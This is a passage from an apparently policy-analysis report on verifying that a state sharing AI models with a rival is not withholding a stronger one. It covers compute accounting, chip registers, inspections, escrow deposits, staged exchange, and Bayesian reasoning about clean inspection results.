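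Harack and colleagues point out that a state has a finite amount of computing power. The more of it the recipient can match to declared work, the less remains for a secret model. In compute accounting, which is based on this idea, inspectors track AI chips and what they are doing, and assume that any computing time they can't explain went to a secret model.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. Secret data centres are harder to find because they can look like warehouses, and because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites. Manufacturers would report their chips' serial numbers and buyers, owners would report where their chips are, and inspectors would visit a random sample.

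Suppose the register lists 5 million chips and the sharer has secretly moved 20,000 of them, or 0.4%. Inspectors who ask to see 1,000 chips at random have a 98% chance of picking at least one that is missing. But chips also go missing for innocent reasons, such as when they burn out and owners throw them away. If one chip in 200 has been lost this way, a sample of 1,000 would turn up about five missing chips if the sharer were honest and nine if it were not, which is too small a difference to tell the two cases apart reliably. A much larger sample would distinguish them, but only if the inspectors knew the rate of innocent losses.

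Sampling also can't catch chips that were never registered, either because their owner bought them before the register began or because a secret factory made them. Harack and colleagues note that the money and skilled people a country puts into known chip production are not available for secret production, which somewhat limits the second possibility. A Chinese recipient would also worry that the records would come largely from Nvidia and its suppliers, none of which China controls.

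Satellites and electricity data offer a partial check on the register. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 20,000 chips need 28 megawatts. A site that size needs a substation and large cooling equipment, which a satellite can photograph, and its waste heat may show up in infrared images. The sharer could avoid detection by dividing the chips among ten factories that already use a lot of power, or by building underground or underwater. Baker and colleagues observe that few companies have ever built an underwater data centre, so a state that hired one would add to the number of outsiders who might reveal the site.

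Once inspectors know about a site, they can count its chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. They can also check the building against its plans during construction, as nuclear inspectors do, to rule out hidden rooms. These measures don't show what the chips are computing.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

A recipient could check a sample of the sharer's declared work by having a trusted computer rerun it. The recipient would also need to know that the sharer's chips did nothing else. Baker and colleagues describe three kinds of equipment that could help.

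The security features behind attestation could also make each chip sign a record of everything it ran. This would provide the most complete evidence, but only if the chips' owner could not bypass those features. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. If the chips turned out to be insecure, the sharer might have to replace them. Replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

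Network taps, devices on the cables between chips, could copy a random sample of the data the chips exchange. Inspectors would compare the sample with what the declared work should produce. Capturing all the traffic would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware next to the chips.

Power meters and other sensors are simpler, and would show whether the chips were busier than the declared work requires. But inspectors have to estimate how much power the declared work needs, and the extra power used by a small secret job can fall within the margin of error.

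Scher and Thiergart instead favour restricting the connections between groups of chips, so that the chips can answer questions but can't easily train a large model together. They give 128 chips as an example of one group. If such a group produced 10,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, it would need to send out only 40 kilobytes a second. To train a model with a trillion weights, the groups would have to exchange adjustments to those weights, and each exchange would take about a terabyte at one byte per weight. At 40 kilobytes a second, a single exchange would last more than nine months. However, developers have found ways to compress these adjustments. If they could shrink them by a factor of 1,000, an exchange would take seven hours, and a cheat willing to train slowly might manage with a few exchanges a day.

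### People, spies and unexplained results

OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, by Baker and colleagues' count, and Google's on Gemini names 1,254. Any of them could have exposed a secret. Under a formal whistleblower programme, employees could read their employer's declaration, meet the recipient's inspectors regularly and in person, and collect a reward for reporting anything missing from the declaration. Inspectors could also interview employees and compare their accounts.

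Suppose 300 people know about a withheld model, and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 78%. With 30 people, the chance falls to 14%. Fewer people will need to know as AI systems take over more of the engineering. Assuming independence also overstates the chance of a report, because a government would choose loyal people and watch them, as the Soviet Union did.

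The recipient's intelligence agencies can look for a stronger model without the sharer's permission, by recruiting an engineer, intercepting messages or breaking into a network. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than from its own inspectors. But Harack and colleagues doubt that spying could reliably reveal everything that a rival's data centres compute. Evidence from spying is also awkward to use, because an accusation may expose the source.

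China could also look for results that the delivered model can't match. When an American laboratory announces a major proof, Chinese mathematicians could give the delivered model the same problem and a similar amount of computing time. One failure would mean little, because the laboratory may have had a clever mathematician or better luck. But if the model repeatedly failed on problems that American laboratories were solving, China would have good reason to ask how they did it. A sharer hiding a stronger model could avoid this test by not publishing its results. If a withheld model finds security holes in Chinese software, American agencies could use them quietly, and even a victim that noticed an attack might not know who was behind it or whether AI had helped.

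### How soon the methods could be ready

Baker and colleagues organise the main methods into six layers. Each could eventually detect cheating without the others, though most still need work.

| Layer | What could reveal undeclared work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Current chips are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Data that doesn't fit the declared work | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
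| Power meters and other sensors | Chips that are busier than declared | Estimates are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | A report from an employee | The people involved may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Accounts that don't agree | People may lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages, hacking | Evidence is hard to share |

Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest, because they need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that physical inspections to count chips could also begin immediately, if states allowed them. They estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in less than two years, then attach it to existing chips.

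Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They expected new security features inside chips to take several years to matter, because old chips would remain in use. Devices outside the chips might take only months of focused work to design and install. These estimates are educated guesses about systems that nobody has built at full scale or defended against a determined government. A deal signed next year would have to rely mostly on people, satellites and chip counts.

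### How much could a hidden programme train?

Compute accounting can at least put a number on what the recipient might have missed. The calculation is

operations = chips × useful operations per second × seconds

All three inputs here are assumptions:

- **Chips:** 20,000, which is 0.4% of a register of 5 million.
- **Speed:** 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, about 40% of an H100's theoretical maximum.
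- **Time:** 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds.

Multiplying these figures gives about 6 × 10^25 operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of about 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The hidden chips could therefore train about a dozen such models. The paper proposes banning any training run above 10^24 operations, which the hidden chips would reach in a day and a half.

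Those two models were well short of the frontier even in 2025. The leading developers don't publish how much computation they use to train their current models, but Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. If a frontier training run in late 2026 takes 10^27, which is a guess, the hidden programme could do 6% of one. A whole run in 90 days would need about 320,000 chips of the same kind, which would be much harder to hide.

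If inspectors can account for all but 20,000 chips, the sharer probably hasn't trained a new frontier model from scratch in a secret data centre in the last three months. That is useful, but each part of the claim is easy to weaken.

The hidden chips might be newer and faster, or the sharer might train for longer or have better algorithms. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation a language model needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. If that continued, a training run with methods 16 months newer could match an older run with a quarter of the computation. The table adds these changes one at a time.

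| Hidden programme | Equivalent operations | Share of a 10^27 run |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 chips for 90 days | 6 × 10^25 | 6% |
| With chips 2.5 times as fast | 1.6 × 10^26 | 16% |
| And a year of training | 6.3 × 10^26 | 63% |
| And methods that need a quarter of the computation | 2.5 × 10^27 | 250% |

With all three, the hidden programme could match today's frontier model twice over, although the declared models would also improve during that year.

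### A withheld model made from a declared one

The sharer can train a new model on an existing model's answers. This method, called distillation, takes much less computation than learning the same things from raw text. Distillation alone usually produces a model no better than its teacher, but it leaves more of the secret computing budget for improving the model beyond that level.

A sharer could get a stronger model even faster by copying the weights of its declared model and training them further. If turning the declared model into a much better one takes 5% of the compute of a full frontier run, or 5 × 10^25 operations, the original 20,000 chips could do it in 72 days. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute such upgrades actually take, but they can make a large difference, as the jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 showed.

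For this reason, compute accounting is much better at ruling out a secret new generation of model than a secret improvement to a model the recipient already has. The recipient can reduce this gap a little by training its own copy of the delivered model further. If it gets large gains with little compute, the sharer could have done the same.

Secret training may be a bigger danger in declared data centres than in hidden ones. If a recipient can use power meters and logs to account for the work of 5 million declared chips only to within 5%, the gap could hide the work of 250,000 chips. In 90 days they could do about 8 × 10^26 operations, more than twelve times as much as the 20,000 hidden chips. Harack and colleagues ask how worried a state should be if a perfect verification system covers 80% of its rival's hardware. If the rival has 5 million chips, the other 20% could do about three full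 frontier training runs in 90 days. A recipient with a limited budget might therefore do better to buy more accurate meters than more satellite pictures.

Later training is also hard to recognise in a log. In much of it, the model attempts tasks repeatedly, which takes the same calculations as answering ordinary users. A sharer could truthfully log those attempts as use of the declared model, and the answers would pass every rerun. The sharer would only have to hide the step that adjusts the weights.

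Accounting that starts with the agreement will also miss any model that the sharer trained earlier. Running a copy of such a model may take only eight chips, far too few for any of these methods to detect. Its lead will shrink as the sharer's declared models improve. If it is 10 points ahead on Epoch's index and the declared models gain 14 points a year, they will overtake it in about nine months. A recipient could also ask for the sharer's past training records, but it would have no independent measurements to compare them with.

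### When inspection reveals too much

Better inspections would narrow many of these gaps, but the sharer may have honest reasons to refuse them. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their government attack or outcompete the state they are inspecting, so sometimes no level of access satisfies both sides. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this trade-off is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons.

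Their model has one state that might arm secretly and another that watches it. If the watching state relies on its own spies and satellites, a deal can last only if arming doesn't pay. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, the condition is

(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that hasn't succeeded yet. G is how much better off the cheat is if it succeeds than if it is caught and punished, and k is what the attempt costs. S is what the two states save by avoiding a conflict or an arms race, so it is the most the watching state can offer as a reward for honesty.

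Suppose λ is 10%, G is 100, k is 2 and S is 20. The temptation on the right-hand side is then 8, so τ must be at least one in three. If spies detect only 15% of attempts, the deal fails. Inspectors could raise the detection rate to 40%, which would be enough if nothing else changed. But inspectors also learn where the other side is weak, which makes a conflict less damaging for their own government and so lowers S. If S fell to 7, the deal would fail even if inspectors caught every attempt.

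The model assumes that everybody knows immediately when a state has succeeded in arming itself. But a state that trains a better AI model can keep quiet about it, so a recipient would need an even higher chance of detection than this condition suggests.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three periods of history. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors in Iraq because he feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow him, not because he still had weapons to hide. Other governments took this as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the war in 2003. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to ensure that Germany stayed weak, while Britain feared that they would expose British weaknesses. The most successful agreements of the time limited battleships and other capital ships, which spies could count without permission. Most Cold War agreements also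 covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

A satellite can photograph an AI data centre, but finding out what it is computing requires access. Such access might reveal the sharer's training methods or what its military uses AI for, and a list of sites would help an attacker. *Dual Use Deception*, by Vaynman and Volpe, studies a related problem, that states want to limit a technology's military use without giving up its civilian value. Most AI chips could be used for either purpose.

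Harack and colleagues reply that the trade-off depends on how much a check reveals beyond the answer it is meant to give. They too propose sealed records and a data centre that both sides trust, which would reveal only whether the work complied. If a human had to inspect the work, the assessor could report only yes or no to each question and, in an extreme case, might agree to live in isolation for years afterwards. For military sites, they suggest putting monitored chips in containers that the owner can move to undisclosed places. Baker and colleagues add that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, despite the risk of attack.

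Such methods would help most with computers the sharer has declared, because they can't seal the records of a data centre the recipient doesn't know about. If China suspected that an American air base had such a data centre, an inspector would still have to visit, but the inspection could be narrow. The base could cover its aircraft and screens, and the inspector could carry an information barrier that reported only whether a building was using more than, say, 1 megawatt. That would detect 1,000 busy chips in a building that otherwise used little power, but it would miss eight chips, which might be enough to run a withheld model.

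## Terms of exchange that make cheating costly

A sharer that could hide a withheld model on eight chips may still decide against it if the deal makes the consequences of cheating severe enough. Negotiators can increase the penalties for getting caught and limit how much the recipient has at stake on any one day.

Most of the theory behind such terms concerns a promise not to threaten other countries' survival (Patell and Guest), so applying it to a promise to share models is an extension. A country notices when its rival attacks it, but a recipient may never notice that the sharer has kept a better model. The sharer will discount any penalty by its chance of escaping detection, so the penalties in a sharing deal have to be larger.

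### Four ways to attach a cost to a promise

A state can make its promise more believable by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of cost by when the state incurs it and whether it depends on what the state does later. The examples here apply these kinds to sharing AI.

| Kind of cost | When the sharer pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | The president promises in public to share, and loses face if the models stop |
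| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | The sharer pays for a data centre in the recipient's country |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The sharer pays the running costs of that data centre every year |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers the money by keeping the promise | The sharer leaves a deposit with a third country |

Sunk and instalment costs don't prove good faith, because they can't separate honest sharers from dishonest ones. Suppose the recipient's concessions are worth 40 to the sharer. An honest sharer gives up 15 by handing over its best model, so the deal is worth 25 to it. A dishonest one gives up only 5 by handing over a weaker model and also keeps a secret lead worth 50, so the deal is worth 85 to it. Both would pay an entry fee of 20, but only the dishonest sharer would pay 30. Patell and Guest reach a similar result for the promise they study.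 An aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, so it will give up at least as much to look restrained.

Tying hands works differently, because it changes what a state wants to do later. In Patell and Guest's model, a state that breaks its promise gains V and loses m, so it keeps the promise whenever m is at least V. Restrained and aggressive states both make the promise, so it doesn't reveal which kind the rival faces, but the rival can rely on it because both kinds will keep it. But if the recipient has only a one in ten chance of discovering a withheld model, and the sharer keeps its gain after exposure, m has to be at least ten times V.

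A government that cheats is unlikely to suffer much from a damaged reputation. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary when the country seemed to benefit. They suggest giving Congress more oversight, which would at least let more people object. At present, the defence secretary can waive normal reporting on some of the Pentagon's most sensitive projects, known as "special access programs", so that only a few senior members of the relevant committees and their staff learn of them. Patell and Guest propose ending such waivers for weapons derived from AI. If the United States ended them for AI models too, it would be harder to withhold a better model without Congress finding out.

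They consider reducible costs more promising, because a deposit doesn't depend on voters' anger or on other governments' ability to retaliate. The gain from cheating may outgrow a fixed deposit, so they suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or choosing something that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

Unlike a personal assurance, a deposit binds the next president as well as this one. But the next president may want the secret lead more and decide that it is worth losing the deposit. Patell and Guest think regular diplomacy helps a little here, since each round gives the other side new evidence of what the current government wants.

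### Making cheating impossible

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that makes it impossible or very difficult for a state to break its promise later. Building GPS satellites without the function that degraded the civilian signal is a small example. A sharer might similarly fit its chips with locks that prevent them from training any model missing from a register.

The hardware for such locks could take several years to develop. The recipient would also have to know that the sharer had no other chips. Patell and Guest make the same point about their own guarantees, which are convincing only if the rival can rule out powerful AI systems it does not know about. A foreclosure guarantee against withheld models therefore depends on the inspections it is meant to make up for. Locks on known chips would still be useful, because they would force a cheating sharer to obtain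 other chips.

Such guarantees are also hard to sustain with AI, because a declared model with every agreed restriction could help the sharer's engineers design a successor without those restrictions. Patell and Guest consider having each model refuse to work on any successor that lacks the guarantee. They warn that nobody knows how to do this reliably, and that a model whose goals its developers can't change would be dangerous in itself.

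### Staged exchange

In a staged exchange, the recipient makes its concessions gradually as models arrive. The United States might deliver a model each quarter, and China would take its next step, such as sealing another data centre, only after its engineers had tested the model for a month. The steps should be reversible. Sealing a data centre is better than dismantling it because engineers can unseal it in a day but can't quickly rebuild it.

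This mainly eases the doubt about whether sharing will continue, because the recipient never gives much before it gets the matching delivery. It also gives the sharer a reason to keep going. Suppose the sharer gains 10 from each quarter's concessions and loses 7 by making each delivery, so it nets 3 a quarter for as long as the deal lasts. If each quarter's delay reduces the value of a gain by 5%, all its future gains together are worth 3 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 57 today. Withholding a delivery would save the sharer 7 but forfeit that 57, so it does better to keep delivering.

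The sharer would give up the future gains from the exchange if cheating saved it more than those gains are worth, which might be the case when the model it has to hand over brings a decisive advantage. Splitting the concessions into smaller steps doesn't help, because the sharer can't deliver a breakthrough in pieces. If the agreement has a fixed end date, the sharer has no future gains to protect at the last delivery, so the recipient will expect it to cheat then and may prefer to leave early. An agreement with no set end, which either side can stop at any time, avoids this problem.

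Testing each model before making the next concession also helps the recipient check that the delivered model is what the sharer described. Testing can't reveal that a better model is being withheld, because a sharer can deliver its second-best model on time every quarter. But the recipient can link its concessions to the delivered model's scores on its own private tests, so that it concedes less for a weaker model. For example, the agreement could tighten the limit on China's training runs as the delivered model's score rises, so that China could train larger models if the United States delivered a weaker one. This also reduces the lemons problem, since an honest sharer with a very good model would get larger concessions for it.

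The recipient's response to a missed delivery could be automatic. Patell and Guest point to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which any participant could report a serious violation to the UN Security Council. Sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. In a sharing deal, the restrictions China had accepted could lapse every quarter unless China confirmed that it had received a satisfactory model. The United States couldn't block the lapse, but an honest mistake in testing could end the deal.

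### Deposits and chips held abroad

In an escrow, an independent third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the depositor keeps its promise. In the earlier calculation, a sharer caught cheating lost 30 in concessions and reputation. If its secret lead is worth 100, the deposit has to make up the rest to deter cheating.

| Chance of detection | Deposit if exposure ends the gain | Deposit if the sharer keeps the gain |
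|---|---|---|
| 10% | 870 | 970 |
| 50% | 70 | 170 |
| 90% | None | 81 |

A deposit makes good inspections more effective but can't replace them. If the recipient has no chance of detecting a withheld model, no deposit is large enough to deter cheating. Escrow works better against the risk that sharing will stop, because everyone can see when a delivery doesn't arrive.

Patell and Guest describe three difficulties with deposits. If the custodian returns the deposit on an agreed date, the sharer can wait until then to cheat. The right amount is hard to set, because a sum large enough to deter cheating may be more than any legislature would approve. And a sharer with overwhelming power might take the deposit back by force.

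For the first difficulty, they suggest using computing power as the deposit. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and continue to use them over a network. The deposit could stay there indefinitely, because the United States would lose nothing while it kept its promise. If it broke the promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. At $30,000 each, 500,000 chips would be worth $15 billion.

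The United States would hesitate to run its most secret models there, since the host might try to copy the weights. The chips would mostly do ordinary commercial work, so losing them would hurt American companies more than it would hurt a secret military programme. Chips also age, so the United States would have to keep replacing them to maintain the deposit's value.

The host would need to be a country that both governments trusted and neither could easily coerce. Formal neutrality isn't enough. Crypto AG was based in neutral Switzerland, but the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it and rigged encryption machines it sold to other governments. Governments still look for trusted hosts. RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* reports that Kazakhstan came up as a possible custodian in 2026, when negotiators were deciding what to do with Iran's enriched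 uranium.

Patell and Guest propose guarding against the use of force by having the host destroy the chips as soon as it sees the United States attack. The attacker would then have to strike two countries at once. But if a sharer keeps a better model for itself, the host has no such obvious event to react to. It would have to judge disputed evidence, perhaps from a spy whom the recipient refuses to name. If the recipient stood to receive the chips, it would have a motive to invent a violation. The agreement should require the host to destroy or switch off forfeited chips, so that nobody profits from a false accusation.

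### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

Nuclear power offers a precedent for insuring a buyer against a cut-off. Most reactors run on low-enriched uranium, which only a few countries produce. A country that fears losing its supply has a reason to build its own enrichment plant, which could also make material for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore keeps a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan, for member states that can't get fuel any other way.

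The last shipments of uranium reached the IAEA fuel bank in late 2019, according to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*. The bank is cheap for a guarantee of this kind. Voluntary contributions came to $150 million, which the agency expects to cover 20 years of operation, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA fuel bank receives first delivery of uranium*.

A country can draw on the bank only if exceptional circumstances have disrupted its supply and it can't buy fuel elsewhere. Under the IAEA's rules, inspectors must also have found no diversion of the country's declared nuclear material, and the agency's board must have no open questions about inspections there. The country pays the full cost of restocking the bank and may use the uranium only to make fuel for power reactors.

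The most useful lesson for AI concerns ownership. As the Arms Control Association (2015) explained, the bank could offer a credible assurance only if the agency could release the uranium without the original supplier's consent. A similar bank for AI might work like this:

1. Whenever the sharer starts hosting a new model for the recipient, it deposits an encrypted copy of the weights in a third country.
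2. The custodian checks that the copy's fingerprint matches the one that the sharer's chips report for the hosted model.
3. Software splits the decryption key into five parts, any three of which will open the file, and five countries hold one part each.
4. If the sharer cuts off the service, the key holders vote on releasing the weights to the recipient.

With such a bank, foreign governments would still have had a copy they could run after a ban like the one that shut down Fable 5 in June 2026. The bank would ease the fear of losing hosted access, but a stored model loses value faster than stored uranium. Uranium enriched in 2019 still works in a reactor today, whereas a model falls about 14 points behind on Epoch's index in a year. The recipient would also need chips to run the released model. And a sharer could use the rule about open questions to block a release, by accusing the recipient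 of some violation just before cutting it off.

When the bank's operators described it in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, nobody had yet requested fuel from it. Perhaps the bank discourages suppliers from withholding fuel to apply political pressure, or perhaps the market has been reliable enough without it. Either way, nobody knows how the IAEA's board would act in a real dispute.

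### Sharing in both directions

If each state gives the other its best model, each can punish a broken promise by stopping its own deliveries, which gives both a reason to keep sharing. Two-way sharing also helps each state check the model it receives. When Britain and the United States began exchanging warhead designs in 1958, each could judge the other's designs because it had built similar weapons itself.

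That reason is stronger when the sharer has more to lose. The United States would lose little without Chinese models if its own were far better, and many of China's best models are already free to download. China might have more to offer in specialised models, such as those trained on data from its factories.

Two-way sharing does little to expose a withheld model. Both governments could withhold their best military models, each assuming that the other was doing the same. Two-way sharing also requires the recipient to keep building frontier models, which the sharer may have wanted to stop. Reciprocity is more useful for inspections. If American inspectors may enter a Chinese data centre only when Chinese inspectors may enter a similar American one, neither government can demand access that it would refuse to give.

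### A project with engineers from both states

The recipient's own engineers could help build the models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a joint AI project between the United States and its allies, which would share only selected evidence with rivals. Including Chinese staff would go well beyond that proposal.

Before a large training run, people inside the project have to know when it will start, how long it will last, how many chips it will use and what data the model will learn from. Belfield expects such a run to be harder to hide in a joint project than in a national one. If Chinese engineers were among the people who knew these details, China would see each of the project's models being made, and would know what the delivered model was and whether the project had a better one. It would also learn the methods, which it couldn't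 get from the weights, and could use them if the United States later withdrew. This arrangement would do more than any other to reduce all three doubts.

The sharer could secretly run a second project outside the joint one, with its best engineers. Belfield suggests gradually bringing private and national projects into the joint project by selling the most advanced chips to it first, and perhaps eventually only to it. A secret project would then have to use older or smuggled chips. The sharer could also retrain the finished weights in private. Belfield would send the weights only to licensed organisations, which inspectors would monitor much as they monitor power stations for diverted uranium.

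A joint project would have extreme disadvantages for the sharer. Belfield rates even a project among allies as the least feasible option, behind company and national projects, and thinks Washington would insist on making the main decisions. Security would be an even bigger problem. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most damaging Soviet spy in the wartime atomic project, was a naturalised British citizen working for an ally. In a project with a rival, the rival's engineers would learn the methods through their work and take that knowledge home, without needing to spy. Joint projects can also be slow. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor whose partners include the United States, China and Russia, is nine years behind schedule, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

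### Publishing the weights

A sharer could also publish the weights online for anyone to download. It could never take them back, so this is a true foreclosure guarantee for that one model. Researchers everywhere could test the model, which would make it harder to pass off a deliberately weakened one as good. The recipient would get the same file as the sharer's allies, so it needn't worry that they had received a better version.

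Publishing a model doesn't show what the publisher has kept. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120B on 5 August 2025 and two days later released GPT-5, a stronger model whose weights it didn't publish. Publishing one model also doesn't oblige the publisher to publish the next.

Publishing the weights also weakens the bargain, because the recipient gets them whether or not it makes any concessions. The sharer can hope for concessions only in exchange for future models. Criminals and terrorists get the weights too and can remove the safeguards. Both governments might therefore prefer to publish only models that are a generation or two old, which would give China little that it lacks.

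### Why the recipient should keep a programme of its own

A recipient with its own AI programme loses less if the sharer breaks a promise. Stafford and Trager found that the recipient's ability to resume the race also gives the sharer a reason to keep delivering. The recipient also has people who can judge what it receives, like the Chinese physicists who caught the error in the Soviet bomb data.

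Suppose China closed its frontier programme and needed 18 months to rebuild it. If the United States stopped sharing, the frontier would advance about 21 points on Epoch's index before China was ready to train its next model. If China instead kept a smaller programme that trained models under a size limit, its engineers would stay in practice, its data centres would keep working, and it could expand the programme within months.

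The fuel bank allows for the same caution. The IAEA says that the bank doesn't affect a member's right to build its own fuel facilities. Iran bought a stake in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, in the 1970s but never received any fuel from it, and has long cited this to defend its own enrichment programme.

If the recipient keeps its own frontier programme, the sharer loses part of what it wanted from the deal. The recipient could study the delivered models, use what it learns to improve its own, and then leave the deal stronger than it started. The sharer would also have to check that the programme stayed within its limits, which is harder than checking that a building is empty. And if the deal was meant to reduce racing, it would still leave two frontier programmes in place.

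The sharer also benefits if the recipient could recover from a broken promise, because the recipient can then accept weaker proof that the sharer is honest, and the sharer has to expose fewer of its data centres and military secrets. The two governments could therefore negotiate inspection access and the future of the recipient's own AI programme together. The more of that programme the recipient gives up, the more access its inspectors should get.

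### Starting with protective tools

Rivals have shared technology when the giver also benefited from the other side's safety. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

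*Keep your enemies safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines American decisions about sharing nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan. Ding argues that a shared interest in safety isn't enough when the technology is complex. The experts must also have built up trust beforehand, because they have to work closely together to pass it on, which risks giving away secrets.

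In the 1990s American and Russian weapons scientists worked together to secure Russian nuclear material. Many of them had met in 1988, when each country let the other measure one of its nuclear tests. When China asked for help with nuclear locks in the 1990s, the United States refused. By then the locks were more complex and more closely tied to the weapon's design. American and Chinese weapons laboratories had only recently begun contacts, which ended amid accusations of Chinese spying.

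After 2001 the United States spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons, with equipment such as helicopters and radiation detectors, but it didn't share its most advanced locks. Pakistani officials feared that American devices would contain a hidden kill switch. A recipient of AI tools would have the same worry, and could ask for a design it can build itself instead of a finished product.

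Such contacts can also lapse. China and the United States opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing about ten years ago, but rivalry has since derailed the official work, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. NTI helped organise a meeting of experts there in July 2026.

These cases suggest starting with narrow protective AI tools. The United States could share software that finds security holes in hospital systems, or that screens synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the nuclear locks but warns that helping to make Chinese AI safer could also make it more capable. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, began largely as safety work but also made the models much more useful. RAND considers it safer to cooperate on risk management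 and incident reporting. Bucknall and colleagues also favour shared protocols, along with research on verification, which a later sharing deal would need anyway.

The objection is that none of this reduces the fear that the other side has a stronger general model. A Chinese government with excellent American tools for protecting hospitals would be just as unsure which models were running in Oregon. The Soviet Union learned about nuclear locks in the early 1960s, when it had a few thousand warheads, but it still built up to about 40,000 by the mid-1980s. Keeping small promises is some evidence of good faith, and the experts who worked together will know whom to call. But a sharer that planned to withhold its best model would also keep the small promises, because it gives up little by doing so.

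## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

Suppose the recipient has tested the delivered model, rerun a sample of the sharer's logged work and searched for undeclared chips, and has found nothing wrong. Either no stronger model exists or the checks missed it. To estimate how likely each possibility is, the recipient can use Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief given new evidence.

### From clean results to a belief

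Suppose a recipient initially believes there is a 30% chance that the sharer is withholding a stronger model. Each check would expose a withheld model 60% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time if there is none. All three figures are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

Out of 1,000 such deals, the sharer would be withholding a model in 300 and honest in 700. The first check detects 180 of the 300 and misses the other 120. It also raises false alarms in 35 of the honest deals, which leaves 665 with a clean result. Of the 785 deals with a clean result, 120 involve a withheld model, so one clean result lowers the recipient's belief that a model is being withheld from 30% to about 15%.

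The same step in terms of odds is

new odds = old odds × (chance of a clean result if a model is withheld) / (chance if none is)

The fraction is 0.40 / 0.95, or about 0.42, so each clean result cuts the odds by more than half. A second clean result lowers the belief to 7%, and a third lowers it to 3%.

An alarm moves the belief much further. The first check raises an alarm in 215 deals, and 180 of those (84%) involve a withheld model. But an honest sharer has a 14% chance of setting off at least one alarm in three checks, and one alarm with two clean results leaves the belief that a model was withheld at 48%. The recipient should therefore check again before accusing the sharer. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026) includes a similar step in a scheme to search satellites for hidden nuclear weapons, where a suspicious reading leads to a second inspection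 from closer range.

The recipient can multiply by 0.42 for each check only if the checks are independent, meaning that a model missed by one check is no more likely to be missed by the next. Suppose all three checks start from the sharer's own list of data centres. They will all miss a model that runs somewhere else, so in the 120 deals where the first check missed the model, the other two miss it as well. After three clean results, the recipient's belief is still near 15%.

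More checks can't push the belief below a floor set by whatever all of them would miss. Starting from 30%, and assuming that the recipient clears up every false alarm, the floor is:

| Share of withheld models that no check could find | Lowest belief the recipient can reach |
|---|---|
| 40% | 15% |
| 20% | 8% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 1% | 0.4% |

A fourth check of the same kind is therefore worth less than one that fails for different reasons. For example, an engineer can report a secret model without knowing where its chips are.

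*Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) already applies this method to inspections, in an example where one fictitious state inspects another's supposed warhead. The design comes from AWE, Britain's nuclear weapons establishment. The paper's model allows for an inspector who thinks that the host would present a fake only if it felt very sure of passing. Likewise, if a sharer withholds a model only when it expects to go undetected, a check that catches 60% of cheats in exercises will catch fewer in practice.

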